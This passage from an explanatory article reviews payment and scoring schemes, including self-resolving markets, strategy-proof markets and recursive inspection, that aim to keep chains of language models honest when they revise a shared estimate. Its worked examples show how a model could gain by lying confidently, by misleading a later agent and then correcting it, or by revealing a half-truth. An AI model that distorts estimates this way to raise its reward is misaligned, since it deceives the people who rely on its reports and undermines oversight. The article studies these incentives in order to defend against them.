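Gho and colleagues give −1.0 for the OpenAI models on justice, but the five individual results average −0.3.

Accuracy rose on average but fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. The open model gpt-oss-120b improved on only one test, by half a point, and lost 3.3 points on everyday dilemmas. Mid-sized models benefited most. Qwen3 8B, for instance, gained between 11 and 18 points on every test. Gho and colleagues suggest that larger models had less room to improve because they started with higher accuracy.

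It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the challenger. The gain is relative to the model's first answer, so part of it could come from having several attempts. A control in which the model reconsidered without hearing any arguments would separate the two effects. Gho and colleagues do report accuracy up to 8% higher than with AI debate, in which two models argue opposing sides.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether market making keeps models honest. The researchers prompted the models to play their roles instead of training them on the rewards, and used one model as both predictor and judge. The researchers also assumed good faith on both sides and did not test adversarial behaviour. A trial with a challenger that had a stake in a particular wrong answer would be much more relevant to strategic distortion.

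### Scoring a model against a later model

A chain could also dispense with the human judge and use its own last estimate as the standard. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that works this way. If an agent reports q and the final agent reports r, the score is

r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q).

This is the average logarithmic score the agent would get if the event happened with probability r. As in a market scoring rule, the market pays the agent only for improving on the estimate it replaced.

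If r were fixed, the best report would be q = r, but r depends on the earlier reports because the final agent has read them. Two matching reports of 0.99 score much higher than two of 0.50, so an agent gains by making the final agent more certain, whether or not the certainty is justified.

In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the estimate starts at 0.50. The first agent's signal moves its belief to either 0.49 or 0.99, and the only other agent has almost no evidence of its own. Suppose the first agent believes 0.49. If it reports 0.49, the final report will be close to 0.49, with a score of about −0.69. If it claims 0.99 and the other agent believes it, the final report will be close to 0.99, with a score of about −0.06.

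Now suppose that several agents with independent 70% signals follow the first one, each believing the reports it receives. An honest report of 0.49 always has an expected score of −0.69, because the first agent can't expect other people's evidence to move an honest estimate up or down on average. The false report does worse as more evidence arrives:

| Further signals before the final report | Expected final report after the false 0.99 | Expected score for the false 0.99 |
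|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.986 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.936 | −0.31 |
| 8 | 0.865 | −0.63 |
| 9 | 0.840 | −0.74 |

With nine further signals, the first agent no longer gains from the lie. The later evidence points towards the truth whatever the first agent said, and enough of it outweighs the false report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove this for independent signals in general. Their upper limit on the first agent's influence shrinks by a constant factor with each further signal. For signals that are right 70% of the time, it shrinks by about 8% each time. When enough signals follow, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium.

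The last few agents have too few successors to be scored, so they receive a flat fee. The market ends at random, with a small fixed probability after each report, so no agent knows in advance whether it will be among the last few. If scoring an agent requires nine further signals, a company that wants to score about ten agents needs around 19 agents on average, so a chain of three models is far too short.

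Language models may need even more successors. The proof assumes that signals are independent given the truth, but copies of one model tend to share errors. Adding copies may repeat an error without ever outweighing it. Scoring models against the final estimate would then reward them for sharing the error.

There are also equilibria in which every agent always reports the same number, whatever its evidence, because none can do better by deviating alone. Subtracting the previous agent's score from each agent's own makes these equilibria unattractive, because every agent after the first earns nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues call an empirical test of the market the most important next step.

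Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 similar schemes for use with people and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. The main obstacle is that most are too complicated for participants to understand how their answers affect their pay. Language models might handle this complexity better, but the mixed results of Hoshino and colleagues leave that in doubt.

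Lehmann describes a study of 1,284 people in which some participants were told that they would earn most by predicting the answers of a team of expert forecasters. They were more accurate than participants with no incentive for accuracy. Lehmann also points out that a proper scoring rule still works if each answer has only some chance of being checked. A company that can verify a random sample of its models' estimates therefore doesn't need a self-resolving market.

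### Removing the gain from misleading others

When the outcome is observable but a model gets several turns, the model can profit by correcting errors it has caused. Discounting later payments reduces this incentive without removing it. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) tried to remove it completely in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*.

One example is a market on whether a software product will come out in March or June. Alice believes the probability of March is 0.40. Bob would say 0.70 on his own, but he adds 0.10 to whichever month the current estimate favours. The estimate starts at 0.50.

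- If Alice waits for Bob to report 0.70 and then corrects it to 0.40, she expects to earn 0.192.
- If she first reports 0.51, she loses 0.004. Bob now reports 0.80, and Alice expects to earn 0.382 by correcting it. Her total is 0.378, almost twice as much.

Bob's rule isn't Bayesian, and a careful reader would respond less strongly to 0.51. That makes the example more relevant to language models, which may also respond to an earlier number in a crude but predictable way.

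In the version for repeated turns, each agent reports two numbers, its final estimate and the estimate it would have given without influence from others. The market scores only the final estimate from an agent's last turn, then subtracts the score of another agent's uninfluenced estimate instead of the score of the estimate the agent replaced. Alice's payment therefore depends on Bob's uninfluenced estimate of 0.70, whatever she later persuades him to report, so misleading him earns her nothing.

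The scheme costs more because the payments no longer cancel along the chain. With Brier's rule and a starting estimate of 0.50, an ordinary market can lose at most 0.25, however many agents take part. Under the new scheme, the limit is 1 per agent, or 3 for a chain of three. With the logarithmic rule there is no limit, because an agent's payment could be measured against another agent's estimate that was certain and wrong.

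In the version above, the uninfluenced estimate never affects the payment of the agent that reports it, so the agent has no reason to take care over it. The most general version in Ghoneim and Williamson scores both of an agent's estimates and pays for whichever does better once the outcome is known. An agent could then report 1 as one estimate and 0 as the other, and get a perfect score whatever happened, so that version doesn't make honesty the best strategy, despite the paper's title. A safer design would collect each model's own estimate before it reads anyone else's, keep that estimate hidden from the other models, and score it separately.

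### Checking a claim before paying for it

Paying a model according to the reader's immediate reaction can reward half-truths. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example: one fact raises the probability of an event from 0.10 to 0.40, but a second fact puts the first in context and lowers the probability to 0.20.

Suppose a buyer reads some information and then values it with the logarithmic rule, using what the buyer now knows. The first fact alone appears to be worth 0.45 bits, but the two facts together appear to be worth 0.06, so a seller that has both will reveal only the first. Under a market scoring rule, revealing only the first fact would lose the seller 0.07 bits on average, because the payment would depend on the actual outcome.

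The recursive inspection protocol lets the buyer investigate before paying. A language model reads the information on offer and can request other facts from the market that would help assess it. Another model can investigate those facts in the same way, down to a fixed depth. The models decide what to buy at the deepest level first, and each level keeps everything bought below it. They forget anything they read but didn't buy, so sellers can show their information without giving it away.

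Keeping the information bought in deeper searches can change the final decision. Suppose a buyer choosing a meal learns that raw legumes are toxic and rice is unhealthy, and learns from a deeper search that boiling removes the toxins. A simpler protocol would use the fact about boiling only to decide which of the other two facts to buy, and then discard it. The buyer would choose rice even though boiled legumes were better.

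Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a Bayesian buyer expects to do at least as well under this protocol as under any other that uses only purchased information. The theorem takes the sellers' offers as given, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will offer the fact that corrects a half-truth. The researchers have built a server that runs the protocol, but they report no experiment on whether the protocol makes language models more honest.

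They also propose a reward for training models, which extends market making beyond yes-or-no questions. Copies of a model add information in turn until none expects to gain by adding more. The judge then uses everything disclosed by the end to work out how much each addition improved the decision. In the example above, the copy that told the half-truth would lose 0.07 bits under this reward, and the next copy would gain 0.13 bits for correcting it.

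This reward can fail when a true claim is hard to defend. In a counterexample from the same paper, a correct claim would improve a decision by 1. An easy rebuttal would make the claim look wrong, and answering the rebuttal would mean a loss of 100. No copy would accept that loss to defend the claim, so no copy would make it. A chain might likewise lose a true warning if the supporting evidence were too long or technical for the judge to follow.

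### Choices a developer can make

No study has yet shown that any of these payment schemes stops language models from distorting a shared estimate. Audited pivot scoring did reduce overstated confidence, but it applies to selecting contributions, not to revising one number. Developers can also change the workflow itself without knowing what a model values. The evidence for those changes is mixed too, and some of it contradicts the theory.

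| Design choice | What theory predicts | What tests found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn or several | With one turn and payment for improving the estimate, honesty is best. With several turns, waiting pays if the models' evidence is complementary. | Galanis's traders concealed about as much with one turn as with two or three. | A model with one turn can't respond to criticism or later evidence. |
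| Own estimate before reading the inherited one | Models can't herd on that estimate, and any later change becomes visible. Shared errors remain. | Gong and colleagues found that answering first did not restore receivers' use of evidence when the sender was wrong. | Each model answers twice, and the first answer needs its own incentive for honesty. |
| Number or reasons | A probability is enough if signals are independent given the outcome. Complementary evidence may need to be stated in full. | In the recall chains, later models drifted much less when they received only numbers. | Reasons take more tokens and give a model more ways to persuade. |
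| Access to sources | Evidence that readers can check allows more precise communication than unsupported claims. | With full access to the sources, later models partly reversed a shift in the recall chains, but large models corrected almost no errors in the loan chains. | Every model has to read the sources, and planted text can reach more of them. |
| Logged belief updates | A record of sources exposes double counting, but a model can leave its motive out. | In the recall chains, the written reasons rarely showed the influence of the comments. | Li and colleagues expect false alarms and difficulty in running the system at scale. |
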